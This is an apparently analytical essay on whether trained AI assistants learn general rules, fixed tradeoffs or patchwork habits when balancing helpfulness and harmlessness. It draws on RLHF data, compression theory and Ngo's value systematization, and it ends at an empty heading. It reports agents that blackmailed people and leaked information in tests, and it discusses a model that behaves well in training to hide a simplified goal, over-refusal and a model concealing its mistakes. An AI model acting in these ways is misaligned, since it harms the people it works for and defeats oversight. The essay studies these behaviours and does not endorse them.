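# Do Trained Models Learn General Rules or Fixed Tradeoffs Between Objectives?

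## The two accounts and what each predicts

Developers of AI assistants train language models towards several objectives at once, mainly helpfulness, which means serving the user's request, and harmlessness, which means neither causing harm nor assisting it. Training examples cover only a small fraction of what users ask, so an assistant's behavior in all other cases depends on what the model learned from those examples. Researchers have two main accounts of what it learns. In the first, the model learns a broader rule from the examples and applies it to new cases. In the second, it keeps the objectives separate and applies the tradeoff it learned in training to each new case.

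*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) discusses a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Someone preparing a fireworks display needs those numbers, and so does someone building a bomb. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's reasoning model o3 with two wordings of the request that asked for the same information. The model gave a full answer with component values when the question was phrased as an engineering calculation, but a one-line refusal when it was phrased more bluntly, as a request to be told how to light the charge. Its written reasoning treated the first version as a technical design problem and worked through the calculations. For the second, the reasoning cited a policy against instructions for weapons and concluded that the model had to refuse.

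On the general-rule account, o3 learned a principle in training, perhaps "refuse when the user seems to want a weapon", and only the blunter wording fell under it. On the fixed-tradeoff account, o3 weighed the usefulness of an answer against its likely harm at a constant rate, and the blunter wording raised its estimate of harm enough to outweigh the usefulness. On a third, patchwork account, engineering language triggered a habit of calculating, the other wording triggered a habit of declining, and nothing in the model connected the two. All three accounts can explain a single pair of answers after the fact. They can be told apart only by their predictions for new cases.

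### How the two objectives get into a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a safety manual or a threat equally fluently. Developers then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are examples of the answers they want. For the safety demonstrations behind GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues put a written policy before each prompt, recorded a model's reasoning and answer, and used a second model to discard the unsafe ones. They then trained on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model had to learn to act as though the policy were there.

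In a preference pair, a person or another AI system sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's best-known set of these pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with separate halves for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* answer, which training then treated as the rejected one. The core of the dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic later varied the order of training too. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with assistants trained only for helpfulness and adds harmlessness training afterwards.

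Bai and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so in practice harmlessness is whatever the pairs reward. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data and found that the winning answer properly declined or explained the problem in only 11.8% of the annotated harmlessness conversations. In 44.5% it was harmless because the model had produced nothing useful, and in 43.7% it was harmful but less so than the alternative. Every pair also counted equally, whether the subject was a rude joke or a violent crime. A model that learns a general rule from such data might well learn a different rule from the one its developers intended.

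Helpfulness and harmlessness can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators judge each pair twice, once for each objective. In one of its examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the fuller, better organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

A reward model is a network trained on such judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and training pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. The gap between the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), gives the predicted chance that a person prefers A, which is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained separate reward models on each half of the Anthropic data and a third on both. Given a request about an email address, the harmlessness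 model scored a refusal higher, while the other two scored the informative reply higher.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning from feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a very small penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. Because a single score covers both objectives, it already reflects whatever balance the developers struck between them.

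All this leaves open how the model will act in a new *kind* of case. A reworded fireworks question is a familiar kind, because training contained many chat questions about dangerous materials. A model that learned to behave well in chat faces a new kind when it works as an agent inside a company's email system, because the setting, the available actions and the people at risk have all changed. Anthropic researchers note that language-model agents have blackmailed people and leaked company information in test scenarios unlike those in their alignment training.

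### The accounts stated exactly

According to the **general-rule account**, training replaces many examples with a simpler, broader principle that decides new cases. The usual argument for it is compression, since one rule takes less room to store than thousands of separate verdicts. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a related process, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler ones. On this account, the rule need not be good, match what the developers intended, or be something the model could put into words. For example, "Do not materially help anyone cause harm" and "avoid anything that could attract blame" would agree on most of the training examples.

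On the **fixed-tradeoff account**, a trained model keeps separate objectives with the relative weights set in training, and carries those weights into new cases. ("Weight" here means relative importance. Engineers use the same word for the numerical parameters of a network, which are something else.) In its simplest form the model ranks answers by

score = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × harmlessness,

and the ratio w₂/w₁, the exchange rate between the objectives, stays the same from case to case. The estimates of helpfulness and harmlessness may vary as much as they like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A refusal rates 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, which gives 0.82. A full answer to the fireworks question rates 0.9 for helpfulness. If the engineering wording makes the answer look fairly safe, at 0.9, its total is 0.90 and the model answers. If the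 blunt wording brings that estimate down to 0.7, the total falls to 0.74 and the model refuses. The weights never moved.

The **patchwork account** attributes behaviour to many situation-specific habits, with no general rule or stable weights behind them. It most closely resembles shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed for people and others have extended to AI. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by particular rewarding events. Psychologists have a similar dispute about human choice. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the assumption that people compare all options on one common scale of value, and argue that models of choice must then rely on ranks and simple heuristics.

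A procedure for weighing things can itself be a general rule, which makes the first two accounts hard to separate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and Fernandes (2026) fine-tuned models to keep to their stated beliefs and pick the action with the highest expected utility, and in many situations the skill carried over to subjects absent from the training. Those models had learned to apply whatever utilities a problem called for. The fixed-tradeoff account makes the narrower claim that a model carries the particular balance from its training into new situations.

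### Three claims about fixed weights

People who argue about tradeoffs often conflate claims about the training procedure, the model's internals, and its behaviour, but each claim can be true while the others are false.

Some training plainly used fixed weights. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a constant λ, which they varied from 1 to 10. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues instead used reward = helpfulness × safety. A completely unsafe answer then gets zero reward, however helpful it is, and the tradeoff between the two scores varies by case. If an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a safety score of 1, offsetting a small loss of safety takes half as much extra helpfulness. If its safety score is 0.25 instead, it takes twice as much. Yet taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with equal weights, without changing the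 ranking of any two answers with scores above zero. Whether the weights are fixed therefore depends on the scale, so anyone who claims they are has to specify which scale they mean.

The claim that the model contains fixed weights does not follow from the first claim. Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target", part of the series that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) published as *Shard Theory*, makes the relevant point that a quantity that shapes a network during training need not reappear inside it. Bai and colleagues guessed that their reward models might first classify a request as ordinary or harmful and then score the answers by the standard for that class. Such a model would have little need for a fixed tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. Consistent with this guess, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters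 but by only 1.5% in one of 52 billion, which may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Some researchers do build the weights in. Unlike ordinary assistants, the model described in *One Model for All* (2026) takes them as an explicit input, for instance 0.91 for harmlessness and 0.09 for helpfulness, and the paper's examples include settings that were new to the model.

The claim that fixed weights describe the behaviour in new cases is nearly empty if taken loosely. In the discussion under *Value systematization*, a commenter models a person torn between two duties as maximising the sum of two utilities, since the person does eventually act. Ngo replies that the conflict has no defined answer until the person has systematised their values. The commenter also concedes that any set of rules can be rewritten as utility functions, by treating the rules as probabilities of action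 and converting those probabilities into utilities. I think this concession matters more than either side's example, because it means that finding weights that fit behaviour already observed proves nothing. The claim has content only when someone estimates the weights from one set of cases and uses them unchanged to predict another.

A record of which requests a model refused may be too coarse to distinguish the two accounts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows a model's responses to a request for an explicit sex scene under two settings. With harmlessness weighted at 0.8 and helpfulness at 0.2, the model refused flatly. With equal weights, it still refused but offered to write a romantic scene.

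### What each account predicts

| Situation | General rule | Fixed tradeoff | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of case appears | The rule decides it. Answers agree with one another, even where the rule departs from the balance struck in training. | The model estimates help and harm afresh and applies the old exchange rate. | The nearest habit takes over. Cases with the same stakes get different answers. |
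| The context changes but the stakes do not | The answer holds, unless the rule turns on the feature that changed. | The answer holds. | The answer often changes. |
| Training changes one narrow behaviour | The change reaches every case under the same rule, including cases that look nothing like the training. | Either one local estimate changes, or the weights move and all conflicts between the two objectives shift in the same direction. | The change stays close to the trained cases. |
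| Models grow | Broader rules, fewer exceptions. | Better estimates, same exchange rate. | More habits and finer ones, with no common principle. |

There is already some evidence against the second row from two sides. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 sets of prompts. Each set keeps the task constant and varies the user's apparent intent from benign through ambiguous to malicious, with four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Across 20 models, small changes of wording could change whether an answer was safe. A patchwork would behave like that, but so would a model with a fixed tradeoff and a noisy estimate of harm, so paraphrase tests alone cannot settle the matter. The results by subject are harder to explain with a single tradeoff. On hazardous substances, the models were often unsafe somewhere in a set but gave plenty of useful, safe help on the ambiguous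 requests. On privacy, they did badly on both measures. Under a single tradeoff between two objectives, giving up safety should make a model more useful, though a model that is simply poor at privacy questions could do badly on both.

The bottom row is the least useful for telling the two accounts apart. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless tasks is close to zero after pretraining, appears in later training and strengthens as models get larger. The preference also affects the model's predictions of what the *user* will write. This suggests something broader than a set of local habits in the assistant's replies, but a stronger preference in a larger model could reflect either a general rule or a heavier weight on harmlessness.

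The two accounts differ most in the row on narrow training. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to training that had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, and a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its models, interprets nearly the same behaviour differently. It suggests that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that does not serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the user. If Bai and colleagues are right, the damage stays within conflicts between help and harm, and rebalancing repairs it. On the constitution's account,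 the damage could also appear in unrelated tasks, such as a code review in which the model hides its mistakes.

### Why the answer matters

Developers can test an assistant on only a limited set of cases before releasing it, and it will then face many others. If the model has learned a general rule, good results on varied tests give developers some reason to trust it in untested cases, provided that it has learned the right rule. If it has learned a fixed tradeoff, they would need to measure the exchange rate between the objectives and decide whether that rate is acceptable where the stakes are far higher than in training. If the model is a patchwork, test results are little evidence of how it will behave in cases unlike those tested.

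Part of Anthropic's training relies on models learning general rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgement in novel situations. The company's own results have been mixed. *Teaching Claude why* reports that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching the underlying principles could work better.

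Whatever lets models generalize good behavior from one field to others may also let them generalize bad behavior. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports results for reward models trained to prefer harmful answers in a single field. Those trained on medical advice then preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from other fields, and those trained on financial advice did so in 95%. Language models fine-tuned on demonstrations from the same data changed much less, rising on a cruder measure from about 25% before training to between 54% and 58% after it.

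## Theory: when a general rule is the shorter description

Jorma Rissanen gave the compression argument for general rules an exact form in 1978 with the *minimum description length* principle. Given several models of the same data, it selects the one that yields the shortest complete description, counting the cost of stating the model itself. In its two-part form, the length is

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

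L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data D given the model.

The second term depends on how well the model predicts. If a model gives an outcome probability p, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. Recording a yes-or-no answer takes 1 bit if the model gave the correct answer a 50% chance, 0.15 bits if it gave 90%, and 3.3 bits if it gave only 10%. In pretraining, developers minimise a loss that is this same quantity averaged over pieces of text, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it into fewer bits.

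### An example with 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 requests, each labelled "answer" or "refuse", and the reader of the description already has the requests but not the labels. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Memorising the labels takes 1,000 bits, one for each request.

A single principle, such as "refuse anything about weapons", might take 50 bits to state and get 3% of the cases wrong. The description must also mark those exceptions. If they make up a fraction e of the cases, marking them costs

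H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per case. For 3% this is 0.194 bits, or 194 bits over the whole set, and the total comes to about 244.

A rule that scores each request for helpfulness and for harm, then weighs the two scores at a fixed rate, has a longer description. Suppose it takes 80 bits and gets 1% of the cases wrong. Listing its exceptions takes another 81 bits, for a total of about 161. A set of thirty separate habits at 10 bits each would take 300 bits and might leave no exceptions.

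| Description | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Single principle | 69 bits | 244 bits | 1,994 bits |
| Fixed weighting of two scores | 88 bits | 161 bits | 888 bits |
| Patchwork of thirty habits | 300 bits | 300 bits | 300 bits |

With 1,000 cases, the fixed weighting gives the shortest description. It is also a compressed rule, because it replaces a thousand labels with two scoring procedures and one exchange rate. Compression is therefore a good argument against memorising, but it gives no general reason to expect a single principle instead of a fixed tradeoff. Which of the two is shorter depends on how many bits each takes to state and how many exceptions it leaves.

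Which description is shortest also depends on the amount of data. The weighting takes 30 more bits to state than the single principle but saves about 0.114 bits per case, so it becomes the shorter description only after about 264 cases. The patchwork becomes shorter than the weighting at around 2,700 cases. Errors in the labels delay these changes. If annotators flipped 30% of the labels at random, both rules would fit the labels poorly, the weighting would save less than 0.01 bits per case, and the single principle would remain the shorter description until about 3,200 cases.

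Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks change rules with the amount of data as the formula predicts. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the label, and its colour was an easier but usually less accurate clue. Each image also carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns, which was a very accurate clue but took a lot of memorising. According to the theory, a network with little data should rely on colour, then move to shape as the data grows and, where the watermark is available, eventually to the watermark. The researchers report that their networks followed this sequence.

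Colour and watermark both fail as cues when the test images come from a different mix of sources. More data can therefore make a network more reliable in new conditions at first and less reliable later. Preference data for assistants may contain something like the watermark. Bai and colleagues collected the two halves of their data in different ways, so a prompt often shows which half it came from. They guessed that their reward model might sort requests by such clues. A model that did so could predict the training labels very well and still fail on a request that belongs to neither half.

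### Prequential coding

The two-part formula is awkward to use on neural networks because it requires choosing a code for the parameters. Writing out billions of them in full would take far more bits than writing out the labels of most fine-tuning sets. Rounding them shortens the code but alters the model. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how complex the network's learned content is. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a huge network trained on only a few examples must have a short description, yet its parameters may look no simpler than any other network's.

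Prequential coding avoids stating the parameters. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it as a series of messages from Alice to Bob:

1. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a network, the same training procedure and the same inputs. Only Alice has the labels.
2. The network predicts the first label. Alice sends Bob the true label, using a code based on that prediction, at a cost of −log₂ p bits.
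3. Both of them train their copies on the label in exactly the same way, so the copies remain identical.
4. The updated network predicts the next label, Alice sends it, and they continue until Bob has all the labels.

The prequential code length is the total number of bits Alice uses to send the labels. At the end Bob has both the labels and the trained network, although Alice never sent him any parameters. If the network learns a rule early, all the later labels take few bits to send. Memorising doesn't help, because Alice sends each label before the network trains on it. The total is easy to measure because it is the training loss summed over the first pass through the data.

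The code describes the data as well as the model, and its length depends on the order of the examples and on the training procedure. Qiu and colleagues note that the code must record every unpredictable detail of the training data, so it keeps growing at a steady rate even after the network has stopped learning. To measure how much the network learned, we have to subtract the part of the code's length that no amount of learning would have removed.

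### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues do the subtraction with the loss on test examples. Their measure is

EDL = prequential code length − n × test loss,

where n is the number of training examples and the test loss is the final network's average cost per new label. If 1,000 labels cost 300 bits to send during training and the final network needs 0.1 bits for each new label, the excess description length is 200 bits. That is the amount of information from the training labels that now helps the network to predict new ones.

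If the labels are random, the measure is about zero, however long the network trains. The network may memorise every label, but it predicts new ones no better than before.

A single example can teach a great deal when the learner already has the right rule among its candidates. Suppose it is considering 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" in a particular case. If the answer is "yes", the learner can discard the other 1,023 rules, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Such answers are rare, and a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit when averaged over both possible answers. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues distinguish *eliciting* an ability that a pretrained model already has from *teaching* it a new one. They report that first teaching a model multiplication, a related skill, cut the information it needed for the later task by a factor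 of 10 to 100.

This changes how the 1,000-verdict example applies to assistants. A rule's length, whether 50 or 80 bits, depends on what the learner already has. Pretrained models have been trained on a lot of text about injury, blame, professional caution and law, so a principle that builds on those ideas may need very few extra bits. A weighting of helpfulness against harm might also need very few. Nobody can tell from the formula which is shorter without measuring what the pretrained model already contains.

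Donoway and colleagues also show that a rule for rare cases does little to improve average prediction. If the rule saves Δ bits on each case it covers, and those cases make up a fraction π of the data, it saves only π × Δ bits per case on average. For example, a rule that saves one bit on one request in a thousand saves an average of 0.001 bits per request. Pressure to compress therefore does little to make a model learn a separate rule for situations that are rare in training, even if a mistake there would be very harmful.

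The measure can't be used to identify which rule a network learned, because a general principle, a set of habits and a reliable shortcut could all produce the same figure. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers use to balance helpfulness with harmlessness. Their test examples also come from the same distribution as the training examples.

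### Does better compression mean better generalization?

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the loss on the training labels instead of a test set. They take the prequential code length and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. The difference, which they call the prequential regret, is the number of extra bits Alice needed because the network had not yet finished learning.

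The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. Here, the description length depends on which parameters the same training procedure would have produced from other possible labels. The network must fit its training labels almost perfectly, but its parameters must not reveal exactly which labels it saw. The second condition is impossible to check directly for a realistic network, so they tested whether regret tracks generalization in practice.

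They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The networks varied in depth and training settings. For each network, they compared the regret with the generalization gap, or how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images. The correlations were above 0.9 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, an earlier measure of how much information the parameters hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which makes no sense as a description length. All three had failed to fit their training data, with accuracy below 25%.

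The formal guarantee is much weaker than these correlations. It concerns a fixed pool of cases divided at random into training and test cases, and it rules out a number of test errors only if a random division would produce them rarely enough. With ten training cases and ten test cases, for example, a rule could be right on every training case and wrong on every test case. Only one of the 184,756 possible divisions would put all the errors in the test set. But the theorem for deterministic training divides its threshold by the number of possible divisions, so at 95% confidence the threshold is no higher than one in 7.4 million. The guarantee therefore allows a rule to fail on every test case. The same is true for pools of any size, so the evidence that regret matters comes from the experiments.

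Those experiments cover a single family of image classifiers. Yang, Shi and colleagues leave language data and transformers, the type of network behind language models, to future work. A correlation across image classifiers also can't show whether a language model that compresses its training data has learned a principle or a weighting, or how it would handle a new kind of request.

Qiu and colleagues offer compression-based guarantees for language models with billions of parameters. A student model generates candidate training samples, and a stronger teacher model selects among them. The code records only the selections, which takes few bits when the two models largely agree. At the same loss, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones, as we would expect if larger models find broader regularities with fewer exceptions. But the measurements only cover how well a model predicts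 more data of the kind it trained on, not how it would resolve a conflict between two objectives.

### When the simpler solution is less accurate

Bayesian statistics gives another reason to expect simple rules, along with a warning about them. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's parameters, then updates it according to how well that setting fits the data. The probability of a region is the total across all its settings, so a broad region of settings that fit fairly well can be more probable than a narrow region of settings that fit slightly better.

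Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. The learner prefers the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n,

where n is the number of examples, the logarithm is natural, and λ measures the complexity of the solution. Simple solutions occupy broad regions and have a low λ. The first term grows faster than the second, so the more accurate solution wins eventually, but with limited data the simpler one can come out ahead.

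Suppose the more accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower per example but a λ 5 higher. The learner will favor the simpler, less accurate solution as long as n / log n is below 5 / 0.01 = 500, or up to about 4,200 examples. In the verdicts example, the single principle wins at 100 cases for much the same reason, although the penalty for complexity was a fixed number of bits there and grows slowly with the data here.

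Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a danger in this for alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Human values involve many edge cases and fine distinctions, so an accurate representation of them may be complex. A model could use a simpler strategy that complies with the specification on most training examples, without adopting the intended goal. Training might produce such a model even if the data specified the right behaviour so completely that only fully aligned behaviour would achieve the lowest possible loss. A developer who wrote thousands of pages of careful guidance could still end up with a model that follows a crude simplification of it.

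The argument has two weak points. First, developers train networks by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps and doesn't necessarily find the settings a Bayesian learner would prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that gradient descent can behave like Bayesian learning. Small transformers in that experiment first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. However, the simple solution generalized, while the complex one was memorisation. (The order is reversed in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalizes much later.) Second, the argument assumes that the intended behaviour is more complex than the alternatives. That may well be true of human values as a whole, but a pretrained model might already contain a simple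 version of "act as a decent and careful person would".

### From familiar cases to new kinds

A standard result connects short rules with accuracy on new cases. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give it in this form. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n training examples, and that rule has length L, then with probability at least 1 − δ

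error on new cases ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

An 80-bit rule that fits all 1,000 examples will be wrong on at most 5.8% of new cases, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker for longer rules because there are more of them, which makes it more likely that one will fit the examples by luck.

The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Two rules can fit every example and receive a good guarantee, yet disagree completely about anything outside that distribution. Yang, Li and colleagues give an example in which the intended rule accepts any string made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training strings have at most four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two strings may be shorter than a procedure for counting and comparing. A learner that chose the list would get every training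 string right but reject every longer string that it should accept.

An out-of-domain guarantee needs a further property, which Yang, Li and colleagues call invariance. They assume that the right answer depends on only part of the input. A rule is invariant if its answer also depends only on that part. An invariant rule that fits the training examples will also be correct in any new setting that contains the same relevant part.

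They tested this on arithmetic expressions that break down into smaller problems. An ordinary transformer wrote all its steps into a single growing text and could read everything in it. A recursive model opened a separate text for each smaller problem, worked from that text alone, and passed back only the answer. Both were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the ordinary transformer fell to 14.2% accuracy, while the recursive model stayed at 99.6%. At more than five times the limit, the recursive model also dropped, to 76.4%, because some of the smaller problems were longer than any it had trained on.

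In another test the researchers planted shortcuts, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer in training. The ordinary model scored at least 99.7% on familiar cases. When the researchers changed the cases so that the shortcuts no longer matched the answers, it still followed them in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the type of shortcut. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcuts, kept an accuracy of at least 86%. The ordinary model could represent the intended rule, but it had learned a different one that worked equally well in training.

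This kind of guarantee would be hard to obtain for an assistant. In arithmetic, the researchers knew exactly which text was relevant and could hide the rest. When a user asks about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, the wording may be irrelevant or a real clue to their intent, so a filter that removed it could remove information the model needs. Invariance also doesn't cover problems whose relevant part is new, as when an assistant trained on chat starts work inside a company's email system.

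A fixed tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness is no safer in this respect than a single principle. The model could weigh the two the same way in the new setting and still badly misjudge harm, if it had learned to recognise harm from the wording of chat requests.

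## Theory: whether values become simpler as a model learns

The compression argument compares descriptions of a fixed set of data. It is harder to apply to a model's values, because nothing outside the model shows whether they are correct. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2023 that values may still become simpler as an agent learns, much as beliefs do. If so, a model could start with several objectives, as the fixed-tradeoff account describes, and later replace them with one broad principle.

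### Simplicity against conservatism

*Value systematization* compares how an agent's values can become simpler to how scientific theories do. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to treat most animal behaviour as traits that help organisms reproduce. A scientist looking for such a theory balances simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so Ngo proposes that an agent systematizing its values balances simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals.

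Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example of systematizing values. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and they value honesty or fairness as means to that end. Their theory gives clear answers in cases where ordinary morality gives none, but it also contradicts some firm intuitions, so it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In other areas, people hardly systematize at all. For example, few of us feel any need for a unified theory of which foods we like. Ngo warns against assuming that AIs will simplify their values as much as moral philosophers do. He expects early general AIs to be more conservative than people, because a brain has less capacity and less data than a large network and so has more need to simplify.

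Both pressures have plausible sources in a neural network. Gradient descent takes small steps, which should make existing values change slowly. Networks are also biased towards simple solutions, and developers strengthen this bias with techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters. If developers reward a model for accurately describing its intentions in writing before it acts, it may also come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify. Ngo has no measure of either pressure, and doubts that the distance between old and new parameters would work as one, because an agent could keep most of its goals and still change which of them it pursues for their own sake.

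His examples of how an AI's early values might merge include both benign and dangerous results:

| Values learned early | Possible merged value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
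| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the person would have wanted in some idealised setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

Helpfulness and harmlessness most resemble obedience and human morality. An assistant that kept those two separate would weigh the user's request against the possible harm. If they had merged, it would act only on what the user would want under ideal conditions. The two assistants might behave the same way on nearly every training example, since someone who asks for help building a bomb presumably wouldn't want one if he were better informed. They could differ when an adult wants help with something dangerous only to himself, because the second assistant could justify overruling his actual wish by appealing to what he would want under ideal conditions.

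Ngo also suggests that unfamiliar situations may trigger the merger, so that it happens only after training. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. A developer might measure a stable exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness before release, and the model might abandon it later. Ngo admits all of this is speculative.

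### Value concretization

Simplicity can also make values narrower. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is also simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear as training continues. Ngo calls this value concretization. Similarly, an assistant that learned to avoid harm in general might, after long training on chat alone, end up avoiding only harmful text, which would not stop it from deleting a company's records when it later worked as an agent.

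Systematization can lead to concretization. If an agent has ten values and merges nine of them, the tenth then accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would make the agent's values much simpler. An assistant could lose a minor objective this way even if no training example counted against it.

We therefore can't infer from a preference for simple values that a model will end up with broad ones. When the training data are narrow, the broad rule may be longer than a narrow one, as with the strings of zeros and ones in the previous section. So the variety of the data matters at least as much as the bias towards simplicity.

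### The argument for extreme simplification

In 2024 Ngo set out a case for a much stronger conclusion, that very intelligent AIs would end up with extremely simple goals. The usual example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of some tiny molecular pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose reasoning Ngo was trying to reconstruct, calls such an AI a "squiggle maximizer", a newer name for the paperclip maximizer. Ngo presented the argument without endorsing it:

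1. *Intelligence requires compression.* An intelligent agent finds patterns and uses them to store what it knows more briefly. As AIs become superintelligent, strong pressures will compress their representations, including the representations of their goals.
2. *The simplest goals are broad and decomposable.* A goal is decomposable if an agent can evaluate many small parts separately and add up the results. It is broad if it has no tight limits on where it applies.
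3. *Goals therefore drift towards extreme simplicity*, unless the link between intelligence and compression breaks down or some other force intervenes.

A value can be decomposable over space, time, possible worlds or features. Pleasure is fairly decomposable over space, because one could in principle add up the pleasure in each small region. Justice isn't, because no tiny volume contains any amount of justice. Limits on where a goal applies tend to make it more complex. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires defining the room, including its doorways and alcoves, while "everywhere we could ever reach" has a cleaner boundary.

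A goal is decomposable over features if each feature has a fixed marginal utility, so that one more unit is always worth the same, however much of that feature or any other there already is. The simplest goals would then have the form

value = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …,

with weights that never change. This is a fixed weighting. An argument that seems to favour the general-rule account thus ends, when pushed to its limit, in a goal with a constant exchange rate between its parts. That doesn't vindicate the fixed-tradeoff account, because the simplified goal might have quite different features and weights from those acquired in training, or only one feature. But it does mean that an exchange rate that holds across many situations can't by itself show that a model's values have escaped simplification.

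Ngo illustrates the drift toward simpler values with three versions of utilitarianism. In the first, many things have value, such as friendship and knowledge, and each has to be specified. Preference utilitarianism replaces that list with whatever people prefer, but it gives a preference for counting blades of grass the same standing as any other. Hedonic utilitarianism keeps only pleasure. Its most extreme supporters would fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, which already looks a lot like maximising squiggles. The example is weak evidence at best, because very few philosophers hold that extreme view, and those who do still tend to pursue other things in their own lives, such as friendship and music.

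On this argument, the drift could survive training even though a squiggle maximizer would make a terrible assistant, because an AI might understand that it is in training and behave well so that people will trust it later. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its real goal, and the bias towards simplicity could make that goal simpler without changing anything developers see. Ngo's 2023 essay used the same bias to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, suggesting that training might remove a hidden goal that rarely affects behaviour and leave the model motivated directly by human values. Nobody has shown whether training would more easily simplify a hidden goal or remove it.

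### Objections to the drift

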